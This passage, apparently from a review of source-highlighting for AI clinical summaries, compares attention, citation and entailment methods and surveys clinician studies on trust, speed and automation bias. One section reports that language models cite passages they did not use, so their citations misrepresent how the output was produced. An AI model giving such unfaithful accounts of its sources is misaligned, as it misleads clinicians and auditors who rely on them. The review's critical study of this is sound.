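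The results are weak partly because a clinical sentence may mean little by itself. Lanz and Pecina give the example "In that case, notify the cardiology team", which answers a question about chest pain only if the previous sentence mentions chest pain. They tried giving an 8-billion-parameter medical model the wider text, but on its own the model did no better than selecting every sentence. It was useful only as part of the combination, which came seventh of 30 entries in the final test.

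*Loyola at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) used attention to find the evidence and got its best results by combining it with clustering. Both combinations succeeded, which suggests that attention and embeddings are more useful for proposing candidate sentences than for choosing the final ones.

### Citations the model writes itself

Developers can also have the model cite its sources. They number the sentences in the note and prompt or train the model to put the source sentence's number after each statement. This adds only a few tokens per statement and works through any commercial interface. Ordinary software can check that the cited sentence exists, but not whether it supports the statement.

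If the model writes the sentence number after the statement, the number can't have influenced the statement. The model only has to predict which sentence would make a suitable source, and it can do this well without having used that sentence. For example, it might write "Discharged home" because the phrase is common in clinical summaries, and then correctly cite sentence 6. These citations are therefore not a record of what the model did, though they are easy to mistake for one.

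Models do cite passages they haven't used. When Abbas and colleagues changed dates in the source passages, most of the models they tested still gave citations for the great majority of claims made from memory. With the original dates, many of those citations would presumably have been correct, and a reader couldn't have told them apart from citations to passages the model had used.

A correct citation is still useful to a clinician who only wants to check the statement, but it misleads an auditor who treats it as evidence of how the model works, for instance to judge whether a change in the note would change the summary.

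### Checking each statement against the record

An entailment check tests whether a statement follows from a given text. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to whole patient records. A language model splits both the summary and the patient's notes into short statements. For each summary statement, a search program retrieves up to 50 related statements from the notes. The language model then classifies the summary statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by them, and gives a reason.

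In one example, a summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, staff had intubated the patient for a procedure, and VeriFact marked the summary's statement as not supported. A highlighter based on attention or embeddings might have found the right nursing note, but it wouldn't have reported the contradiction.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority decided the final label, with further review of the disagreements. For model-written summaries, the best versions of VeriFact matched the final label on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single-fact statements. Clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of whole sentences and 88.5% of single-fact statements.

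Chung and colleagues compare VeriFact's agreement with the final label to clinicians' agreement with each other, so their percentages don't establish that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, as they suggest. Two clinicians who each match the final label 94% of the time and make independent errors would agree with each other only about 88% of the time, because 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.88. By this estimate, the average clinician was more accurate than VeriFact on single-fact statements. On whole sentences, the same calculation puts the average clinician at about 92%, roughly level with VeriFact.

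The splitting step can also introduce errors. In one case it produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye that such a scan can't detect. Ambiguous abbreviations could cause a more dangerous mistake. If the model expanded "MS" to "multiple sclerosis" when it extracted facts from the invented note, a summary with the same error would be marked as supported. VeriFact is vulnerable to this because it used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write the summaries, extract the facts and judge the statements.

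VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, so it can accept an outdated diagnosis that clinicians have copied forward. It checks only what the summary contains, so it can't detect that the warfarin plan is missing. It needs the most computing power of the text-comparison methods because it processes the whole record as well as the summary. Chung and colleagues ran it on a machine with four data-centre graphics processors.

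### What human-marked evidence measures

The best clinical data for comparing highlights comes from billing, because coders must be able to point to the words that justify each code. For *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) had professional coders mark this evidence in 302 inpatient charts from MIMIC-III. The researchers then trained a convolutional network, an older design than the transformer, with separate attention weights for each code. They trained an unsupervised version on the codes alone and a supervised version that also learned to put its attention on the marked words.

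| Attention | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 40.1 | 33.2 | 36.2 |
| Supervised | 40.5 | 46.3 | 43.0 |

These scores count individual tokens in discharge notes. In one example, a coder marked "Atrial fibrillation". Unsupervised attention highlighted only "Atrial" or "atrial", in three places, while supervised attention highlighted the full phrase twice. Either would lead a reader to a relevant sentence, so token scores understate attention's usefulness for highlighting whole sentences.

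The inpatient coders' marks are incomplete because the coders could stop once they had found enough evidence for a code. Highlighting an equally good mention elsewhere therefore counts as a mistake. When Cheng and colleagues ignored position and compared only the words, F1 rose to 47.7 for unsupervised attention and 56.8 for supervised attention.

Training with all the available marks improved the highlights but not the coding. On the development set, evidence F1 rose from 32.0 to 36.8, while code F1 stayed almost the same (58.3 before and 58.1 after). Developers can therefore make highlights look more like a coder's without making the model better at assigning codes.

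Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, found a larger gap between attention and human-marked evidence. Their networks predicted whether a treatment had increased, decreased or not significantly changed an outcome, and doctors had marked the passages that contained the answers. Even when the researchers pretrained the networks' attention on these passages, less than 14% of it fell on them.

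This result is weaker evidence against attention than it seems, because the reports averaged about 4,200 tokens, and equal attention to every token would give a 42-token passage only 1% of the total. One pretrained network's attention also ranked marked tokens above unmarked ones with an AUROC of 0.88, so it would have been fairly useful for finding the passage.

The low attention may even have been faithful. A network given only the question achieved an F1 of 0.472, compared with 0.520 for the best network given both the question and the report. When Lehman and colleagues gave a network the marked passages directly, its F1 was 0.739. The networks evidently made poor use of the reports. If a network answers mainly from the question, a highlight on the doctors' passage would be plausible but would misrepresent where the answer came from.

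People who mark evidence decide which words would justify a conclusion to a human reader. They don't observe the model, so agreement with them measures plausibility and, if they have marked the text well, support. *The Anatomy of Evidence* tested AttInGrad on 586 pieces of marked evidence, and the best model's highlights shared at least one token with the coder's in about 80% of cases. But the model hadn't assigned the code in 212 of the 586 cases, so a highlight there could match the evidence for a conclusion that the model never reached.

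Some highlights included a drug as evidence for a diagnosis, such as acyclovir for shingles. This counts as an error because a prescription alone doesn't establish the diagnosis, but the highlight would be faithful if the model had used the drug's name. In that case, a single score for agreement with coders would penalize the highlight for accurately showing that the model relied on weak evidence. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* avoids this by evaluating faithfulness and plausibility separately.

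### The methods compared

The choice of method often depends on how much access the model allows. Commercial models served over an interface usually don't provide attention weights or gradients, so the remaining options are the text-comparison methods and, if the interface returns the necessary probabilities, deletion. The computing requirements below are for a 100-sentence note and a 20-sentence summary. "Candidates" means that the method finds sentences that may support a statement but doesn't check whether they do.

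| Method | Importance | Support | Faithful | Extra computing | Access to the summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | No | Candidates | On some models | Little, apart from storing weights | Attention weights |
| Gradients | No | Candidates | Partly | 20 backward passes | Full model |
| ContextCite | No | Candidates | Yes, except with repeated facts | 32 or more runs | Probabilities of supplied text |
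| AT2 | No | Candidates | Yes, if deletion tests confirm it | 64,000 runs once, then less than half a run | Attention weights; full model for training |
| Embeddings | Only relative to a question | Candidates | No | Very little | None |
| Model-written citations | No | Candidates, often good ones | No | A few tokens per statement | None |
| Entailment check | No | Yes, with some errors | No | One judgement per statement, plus processing the record | None |

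## What studies with clinicians have measured

The attention research described so far has barely tested whether highlights help the person reading the summary. Kanwal and Rizzo didn't show their heat maps to clinicians. Yan and colleagues compared ClinTrace's citations with labels from another language model. Feng and colleagues tested their highlights on only one physician, without randomly chosen sentences for comparison.

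The closest evidence comes from tools that link summaries to source text in other ways, such as by comparing embeddings or prompting a language model. Much of it should also apply to equally accurate attention-based highlights, because clinicians see which sentence is highlighted but not how the tool chose it.

These studies measured whether people liked the links, trusted the text more, worked faster and caught more errors. The first three can improve while error-catching gets worse. For example, a doctor who sees "MS" highlighted may wrongly accept "multiple sclerosis" and still like the tool, trust the summary and finish early.

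### Liking

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested highlights very similar to those discussed here. When a clinician clicks on any sentence of the summary, the tool opens the original note beside it, scrolls to the matching sentence and colours it. Between November 2023 and January 2024, 46 clinicians, some of them medical students, tried it in half-hour Zoom sessions on the charts of two invented patients, one with an ankle injury and the other with several years of outpatient care.

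Participants rated the tool highly, giving it an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 answered 9 or 10 out of 10 and six answered 6 or lower. The difference between these two groups, as a percentage of all respondents, gives a "net promoter score" of 35.

The study had no control group, so participants might have liked the summaries just as much with ordinary citations, or with none. Two of the three authors work for the vendor, Abstractive Health. One participant said the tool "saves a lot of time", but nobody timed the participants with and without it. Parambath and colleagues state that they didn't measure verification time, accuracy or the detection of unsupported statements.

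People can also give high ratings to a design that hides errors. The tool links each summary sentence to the note sentence with the most similar embedding, and labels the match "verified" if the cosine similarity is at least 0.70. The team chose that threshold by having clinicians review matches, without a formal statistical test. Participants found a single highlighted location intuitive and sufficient. But the opening sentence of the invented summary draws on two sentences of the note and conflicts with a third, the echo result. The tool would probably highlight only the sentence about the fall, which contains no clue that the diagnosis is wrong.

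Continued use is better evidence than a rating after half an hour that clinicians like a tool. Duke Health's Scout answers questions about a patient's record and attaches a citation to each claim. Selecting a citation opens an "evidence card" that shows the source text. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, counted 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks over 11 months. Of the 342 users they could follow for long enough, 46% used Scout in the sixth month after the month they started. In a survey of 100 users in May 2026, the net promoter score was 57, although the respondents were early users who had joined before the hospital-wide launch.

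Clinicians evidently find Scout useful, but that doesn't mean they use the citations. The main results cover tasks, computing costs and return visits, and don't include how often users opened an evidence card. That figure would be more informative than any of the satisfaction scores. If clinicians open one card in a hundred, they can't be catching many errors through the citations.

### Trust

In the largest trial of linked evidence, Adams, Marx and colleagues collected 7,476 trust ratings, 21 from each of 356 clinicians (*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations for Oncology Decision Support*, 2026). They tested atomic fact-checking, which splits a model's treatment recommendation into single claims and links each to a source guideline. It raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%.

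Traditional explanations also raised trust, but by less. Adams and colleagues report the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). Atomic fact-checking had a d of 0.94, and the traditional methods had a d of 0.25 to 0.50. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 0.94 would put the average rating with fact-checking above about 83% of the ratings without it.

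It isn't clear how much of this effect is due to the links. Atomic fact-checking also breaks the recommendation into short claims and presents each one as something to verify, and either could raise trust without a link. The sources were also guidelines rather than patient records. A guideline can justify a treatment for a certain kind of patient, but it can't show whether a summary has the patient's history right.

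More trust is an improvement only if clinicians place it in correct recommendations. If two out of ten recommendations are wrong, a clinician who trusts all ten has a higher trust score than one who trusts only the eight correct ones, but makes two more mistakes. The 2026 paper *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* warns that almost all types of explanation have changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect.

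Independent replication would also help. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method was created and validated, and it shares six authors with the trust trial.

An older experiment, outside medicine, used a better measure of trust. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) showed 180 students a neural network's attempts to identify birds in photographs. The students then predicted which images the network would get right and which it would get wrong. "Justified positive trust" was the percentage of the network's correct answers that a student expected to be correct, and "justified negative trust" was the percentage of its wrong answers that a student expected to be wrong. Trusting every answer gave no overall advantage, because a student who did so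 would score 100% on positive trust but 0% on negative trust.

Akula and Zhu divided the students at random into nine groups. Five groups each saw maps made by a different method, which coloured the parts of the photo that mattered most to the network. Three saw other kinds of explanation, such as how the image would have to change for the network to give a different answer. The last group saw no explanation. The coloured maps didn't significantly improve trust or reliance compared with no explanation, while some of the other explanations did. Students rated the maps' usefulness at 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations.

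Akula and Zhu's experiment is weak evidence against attention-based highlights in a discharge note, despite the paper's title. They call their maps "attention based", but they made them with image-explanation methods, not from a transformer's attention weights. With about 20 students per group, only a large difference was likely to be statistically significant. The students' task also differed from checking a summary. A patch of colour on a bird's wing shows a student which part of the image influenced the network but is little help in judging whether the answer is right, whereas a clinician can compare a highlighted sentence with the summary. The highlight can therefore be useful even to a clinician who learns nothing about how the model works.

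### Speed

Scout has the strongest evidence for saving clinicians' time. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (2026), Gao, Balu and colleagues recruited 20 doctors, nurses and other clinical staff from seven specialties. Each participant completed a realistic task for ten patients, such as filling in a form for a meeting about cancer cases. Participants used Scout for five patients and the record alone for the other five, and the researchers randomized which came first.

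The typical time per patient (a geometric mean) fell by 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, including the wait for Scout's answer (95% confidence interval about 31% to 44%). Participants also reported less workload, averaging 24 out of 100 instead of 33.

Senior physicians scored the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing which tool the participant had used. Gao and colleagues had decided in advance to call Scout "non-inferior" if the confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than half a point.

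| Quality of finished work | Difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.84 | 0.44 to 1.24 |
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to 0.61 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to 0.43 |

Scout passed on all three and was clearly better on completeness. But for each task, the same physician wrote the task, chose the patients and scored all the work.

The trial can't isolate the effect of the citations because nobody used Scout without them. Without citations, clinicians might have needed only five minutes per patient because they would have checked less, or eight because they would have had to search the record for every claim they wanted to check. The citations would have added about a minute in the first case and saved about two in the second, and the result of 6.03 minutes is consistent with both. Distinguishing between them would require a third group that received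 the same answers without links.

Participants rated their own performance about five points out of 100 worse with Scout, although the physicians who scored the work found no loss of quality. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of information they have found themselves. If so, the citations gave participants less confidence than reading the record themselves would have.

A smaller trial found no clear gain in speed. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked eight physicians 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians alternated between using the record alone and using it with a summary written by GPT-4o. The questions took an average of 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference of 51 seconds that could easily be chance (p = 0.46).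 Accuracy was about the same, at 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without. Seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time. The timings did not confirm this, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful saving.

The references in this trial were also less convenient than highlights. They appeared as a list of note types and dates at the bottom of the summary, and some physicians asked to see each source by hovering over the text instead of scrolling down. As with Scout, the comparison group had no summary at all, rather than a summary without references.

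Verma and colleagues collected a rough measure of how often physicians checked the record, which the Scout studies don't report. For each question, the physicians had to name the record as their source if they had opened it at any point, even just to verify the summary. They named the summary alone for 69.5% of questions, meaning they answered those without checking the record, even though the summary showed where to look.

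The trial's most encouraging result was that physicians who used the summary for more of their answers finished faster, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between summary use and time. But they may have saved some of that time by not checking the summary. Answers from the summary were about as accurate as answers from the record (88.0% and 86.4%), although physicians probably opened the record for the harder questions. If the summary had been less accurate, not checking it could have led to more wrong answers.

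How much physicians checked also depended on the question. They relied on the summary alone 82.7% of the time for past heart procedures, but only 27.6% of the time for reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that confirming something is present is easier than trusting that something missing from the summary is also missing from the record. Highlighting can't help much with an absence, because the record may have no relevant sentence to highlight.

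### Errors caught

The best evidence that links help people catch errors comes from readers who were mostly patients. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, gave 21 people doctors' notes alongside GPT-4 summaries. The readers' median age was 60, and 16 of them came from a patient and family advisory council. In the linked version, hovering over a phrase in the summary coloured the matching passage in the note, and vice versa. Each participant answered half the questions with the links and half without.

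In the first part of the study, every summary contained a real GPT-4 hallucination, and the questions required readers to notice that the summary and the note disagreed. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the reader selected all the correct options and no others. Twenty people completed the study, giving 40 answers with links and 40 without. Readers got 28 right (70%) with links and five (12.5%) without. They were also faster with links, averaging 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9.

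In the second part, readers knew that experts had already corrected the summaries and links. Accuracy was 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). So the links helped most clearly when the summary was wrong, which is when a clinician would need them most.

Readers were about as confident in their answers to the questions about hallucinations without links as with them, even though they got 35 of 40 answers wrong without links. A hospital that surveyed its doctors about confidence could therefore miss both the errors and the improvement with links.

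The size of the effect may not carry over to clinicians. Even without links, doctors would probably notice some contradictions that patients would miss, which would shrink the benefit. But a typical note in the study had only about 300 words, and links should save more effort in a long hospital record. The questions also directed readers to the part of the summary that was wrong, while a clinician reading a discharge summary gets no such prompt and may never hover over the faulty phrase. Even with that prompt and a link to the source, readers still got 12 of 40 answers wrong.

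The links came from prompting GPT-4, after it had written the summary, to match each claim with a passage. Clinical experts checked 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that such links don't necessarily reflect how the model produced the summary. The benefit evidently didn't require faithful links. To catch this kind of error, a reader needs a highlight that leads to text confirming or contradicting the statement, and an attention-based highlight that finds the same text should work as well.

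The hallucinations in the study either contradicted the note or extrapolated beyond it, and none were omissions. But the interface had a feature that might help with omissions. Holding down a key coloured every passage in the note that had a match in the summary, so anything the summary had left out stayed uncoloured. In the invented note, the warfarin plan would stand out because it was uncoloured. The questions didn't test this use, which is a pity because omissions are so common.

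The two trials with clinicians measured the accuracy of finished work, not how many errors the clinicians caught. Suppose one clinician corrects four of the five errors a tool makes, while another misses the only error a different tool makes. Both finished documents contain one error, but only the first clinician caught any. Gao and colleagues checked 187 claims from five of Scout's outputs by hand and found six unsupported, two of which were true but lacked a proper citation. They didn't report whether participants noticed errors like these.

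At a rate of four real errors in 187 claims, clinicians would have to read about 4,700 claims to encounter 100 errors, so a study of error detection has to plant them. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes a study that put errors into simulated discharge summaries. Oncology specialists found 47.8% of them on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, found 97.8%.

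Those numbers leave plenty of room for highlights to help, but they also suggest that a hospital might prevent more errors by having a second model flag suspicious statements than by giving doctors links they may not open. The drawback is false alarms. When Gao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check the same 187 Scout claims, it flagged 17, of which 11 were supported, and correctly passed the other 170. The two approaches would probably work best together, with the second model flagging statements and the links letting clinicians check each one quickly.

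Readers can miss some errors even when they are looking at the right sentence. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task in Scout found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up incorrectly. The output looked plausible, and according to Yeh and colleagues, only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the mistake. A highlight could have led any reader to the right line, but the reader would still have had to work out the dose. To prevent these errors, the Duke team told the model to copy medication information word for word and never calculate a dose.

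### What each comparison isolates

The studies differ most in what the comparison group went without, and this limits what each result can say about links.

| Study | Missing from the comparison group | Improvement found |
|---|---|---|
| Parambath and colleagues | No comparison group | Unknown, though users liked the tool |
| Adams and colleagues | Claim-by-claim checks and links | Trust |
| Akula and Zhu | Coloured maps on photos | None that was significant |
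| Gao and colleagues | The whole tool | Speed |
| Verma and colleagues | The summary and its references | None that was significant |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | Only the links | Speed and errors caught |

There is good evidence that clinicians like and trust these tools, and that one complete tool saves them time. The evidence that the links themselves help people work faster or catch errors comes mainly from 20 lay readers.

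A trial that filled this gap wouldn't need to be large. Clinicians could read summaries with planted errors, half with highlights and half without, while researchers recorded the errors caught, the time taken and the links opened. The researchers should also count how often clinicians wrongly reject correct statements, since someone who doubted everything would catch every error. If clinicians found 48% of the errors without highlights, about 270 planted errors in each condition would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, treating each error as independent. Thirty clinicians would be enough if each read summaries containing nine errors with highlights and nine without. A third condition, with highlights on randomly chosen sentences, would show whether any benefit came from highlighting the right sentence or just from reminding clinicians to check.

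## How highlights mislead clinicians

A highlight's usefulness for catching an error depends largely on the kind of error. Some errors are obvious as soon as the clinician reads the source sentence. Others go unnoticed because the source looks the same as it would if the summary were right, or because the summary has nothing to click on. The examples below use the invented discharge note, sometimes with an extra line in the note or the summary.

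### The right sentence, read wrongly

"Multiple sclerosis" is linked to the right sentence, "PMH: MS, AF", but the diagnosis is still wrong. The clinician can't tell this from reading that sentence, because a patient who had multiple sclerosis could have the same line in her note. Only the echo result in sentence 4 points to the mistake.

A trial in a paediatric emergency department suggests that clinicians are particularly bad at catching wrongly expanded abbreviations. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint posted in October 2026, describes a trial that randomized 153 children to a discharge document that staff assembled from templates or one that a language model drafted. The analysis included 117 cases, 58 of them with model drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the model drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions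 (82%) but corrected only 6 of the 22 wrong abbreviation expansions (27%).

These are small numbers from one hospital. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the expansions, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The surviving errors don't seem to have been dangerous, since reviewers rated no discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. But a wrong expansion could be serious for another patient, as in the invented note.

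The trial tested how clinicians review drafts, not how they use highlights. Its results are still relevant because highlights would probably help most with the errors that clinicians already catch. An unsupported addition has no source, so a good highlighter shows either nothing or a sentence that plainly doesn't match. A wrongly expanded abbreviation does have a source, and the highlighter would show it. Some clinicians would see "MS" and remember that it has two meanings, while others would take it as confirmation that the expansion is right. Nobody has measured which reaction is more common.

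A lost negation is much easier to catch. If the summary said "CT head showed intracranial haemorrhage", the screen would show sentence 3, "CT head: no intracranial haemorrhage". A clinician who opened that sentence and read it, instead of just matching its keywords, would see the error at once. A tool that coloured individual words could make the error harder to notice by colouring "intracranial haemorrhage" and leaving "no" pale.

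Models can also present a past event as a current one. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write one-sentence patient histories from the notes of an earlier hospital stay. In early tests without examples in the prompt, the model often attributed earlier events to the current visit. So the team added three similar cases, each with a physician's summary, to every prompt.

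Suppose the invented note also had the line "Gastrointestinal bleed on warfarin" under the heading "Previous admissions", and the summary said the patient had come in with a gastrointestinal bleed. The highlighter would colour the correct line. If the line included the year, a clinician who opened it would see the mistake. But if only the heading showed that the bleed was in the past, and the tool displayed the line without it, the source would seem to support the summary.

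Errors like this are common enough to matter. Even when ClinTrace found the correct source, only 63% of one model's sentences were fully supported.

### One highlight for several sentences

Suppose the summary says "Warfarin held because of a scalp haematoma." The haematoma comes from sentence 2 and the warfarin from sentence 5, but neither sentence links the two. The link is a reasonable guess, but the doctors may instead have stopped the drug because the patient's INR was too high, and whoever restarts it needs to know the actual reason.

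A highlighter that allows one source per statement might show only sentence 5. That sentence confirms that the doctors held warfarin, and a busy clinician could easily accept the summary's reason as well. Showing both sentences would be better, but the clinician would still have to notice that the note never gives a reason. Highlights can show where each fact came from without revealing that the model invented the connection between them.

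Hidden sources can also make a true statement look false. In *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To*, Sun and Sun (2026) describe a senior general practitioner who used a hospital's AI assistant on a complicated case. The assistant justified a diagnosis with a specific MRI finding, "T2 hyperintensity at T12-L1". The doctor didn't remember this from the radiology reports and thought the assistant had invented it, but then searched and found similar wording in a neurologist's consultation note.

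A link would have made that search unnecessary and shown that the phrase came from a consultation note, not a formal radiology report. Sun and Sun think this matters because a fluent summary can make an interpretation in a note seem as authoritative as a reported scan. They recommend that links show the type of document, its date and the author's role. Their account covers one doctor and three cases, which is too few to estimate how often such confusion happens.

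### Convincing highlights with little behind them

A link from "Discharged home" to sentence 6 confirms a true statement even if the model wrote the phrase because it was common in its training data, not because of sentence 6. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls it a "critical, unverified assumption" that a cited document influenced the statement.

The mistake is harmless for this patient, since the clinician only needs to know where she went. It becomes harmful if the clinician sees 20 such links, concludes that the tool reliably takes the destination from the note, and stops opening them. If the next note ends "discharged to a rehabilitation unit" and the model again writes "Discharged home", opening the link would expose the error, but the clinician no longer does so.

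Strong colour on weak evidence is more immediately dangerous. Suppose the summary adds "No history of bleeding", which the note doesn't say. A tool that always highlights its top-ranked sentence, and colours sentences only by rank, might give its darkest shade to "CT head: no intracranial haemorrhage". That sentence is about bleeding and contains "no", but one scan after a fall can't show that the patient has never bled.

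A clinician who opens the source will catch this error only by asking whether the sentence proves the statement, not just whether the two are about the same subject. The mistake could affect the decision to restart warfarin, because a previous bleed is one of the main reasons for caution.

### Errors that no highlight can show

The invented summary leaves out the warfarin plan, yet the screen looks complete because every statement has a link. A clinician who opens every link will be taken to sentences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 of the six-sentence note, but not to sentence 5, which contains the most important instruction. The clinician might still notice it in such a short note, but probably wouldn't in a record of several thousand words.

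A statement missing from the summary has no link to open, so a tool would need a separate feature to flag important unused sentences. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into commission errors and omission errors. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having contrary information. In an omission error, a clinician fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. Links can help with commission errors by making the contrary information easier to find, but a clinician who relies on them may become more prone to omission errors.

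A source sentence can also be wrong. Suppose the patient's usual dose of warfarin was 3 mg, but a doctor typed 5 mg in sentence 5, and the summary says "restart warfarin 5 mg daily". The highlight on sentence 5 would still be right, because the sentence is important, it supports the statement, and the model may well have relied on it. But a clinician who opened it would see the same wrong dose, which could make the patient bleed. To find the mistake, the clinician would have to check the prescription chart or the pharmacy's records, or ask the patient.

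*Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024), which presents a method for improving citations, warns that even correctly cited passages can be false or misleading without context. Copying forward makes this worse in hospital records. If clinicians have copied the mistyped 5 mg dose into three later notes, a tool that links to all four places will appear to offer four confirmations of the same error.

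### Trust that doesn't follow accuracy

Clinicians could catch many of these errors if they were suspicious of the summary, but experiments on automation bias suggest that they often aren't. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

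The AI was simulated, and a real product might make fewer errors or make them in different places. But a highlighter could build credibility in the same way, since most of its links will be good.

Showing an explanation beside AI advice doesn't necessarily prevent biased advice from misleading clinicians. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023), clinicians diagnosed patients in written cases with help from AI models, some of them deliberately biased. The biased recommendations made the clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Those explanations came from an earlier generation of tools, and a highlighted sentence should be easier to check.

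People may also trust an answer more simply because it has a citation. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the citations were random web links from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. The paper reports that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

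The benefit of random citations seems to disappear when people check them. People who checked them rated the answers 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is mildly encouraging, but the people who checked may already have been more sceptical. They were also members of the public asking whatever they liked, so a clinician reading about a patient might behave differently.

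*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, first alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system based on Llama-4 Scout, along with guideline and textbook passages in which the model had highlighted the relevant sentences. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

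CORA helped overall. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right answers spoiled. The interesting cases are those where either the physician or CORA was initially right, but not both:

| | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to the correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician gave up the correct answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

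Physicians almost always resisted wrong advice when the evidence looked weak, but gave up the right answer in about two thirds of cases when the evidence looked strong. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the information that would make the answer correct, like the CT result beside "No history of bleeding".

It was reasonable for the physicians to give weight to apparent support. CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) where a passage seemed supportive, but in only 50 of 75 cases (67%) without apparent support. Anyone who ignored this difference would have made more mistakes. However, apparent support gave physicians little protection against errors that came with convincing sources.

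The estimate for wrong advice is based on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't control how convincing the passages were. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to call a passage supportive and to change their answer. No group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the study can't show that the citations themselves caused the harm.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found a similar imbalance with a model that displays its reasoning. Physicians rejected the reasoning as circular or hallucinated in 50 cases, and in 49 of those they did not rank the model's final output first. They preferred the reasoning in 265 cases but ranked the output first in only 153 of them, so they didn't simply accept outputs whose reasoning looked good. They still trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct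 ones.

Evidence from working clinics is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't (F1 of 0.57, p = 0.81). The researchers take this as evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the model's text, but the comparison doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

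The Kenyan study *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined wrong advice from a model. Clinicians left their documentation unchanged in 62% of encounters, so they were not following the model blindly. Yet 67 of the 115 actively harmful recommendations appeared in the final documentation. Low overall use of a model's advice evidently doesn't guarantee that clinicians will filter out the harmful recommendations.

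### Whether readers open the links

Links could add to automation bias, but they could also reduce it by making a summary easier to check. A summary without links can contain all the same errors, and the clinician has to search the whole note to find them. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' study, links helped readers catch far more hallucinations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check.

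Which effect wins depends on how often clinicians open the links and on how much the source reveals. Suppose clinicians catch 30% of errors in a summary without links. With links, they catch 80% of the errors whose source they open, but only 20% of the rest, because an unopened link reassures them. If they open a fraction q of the links, the share of errors they catch is

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

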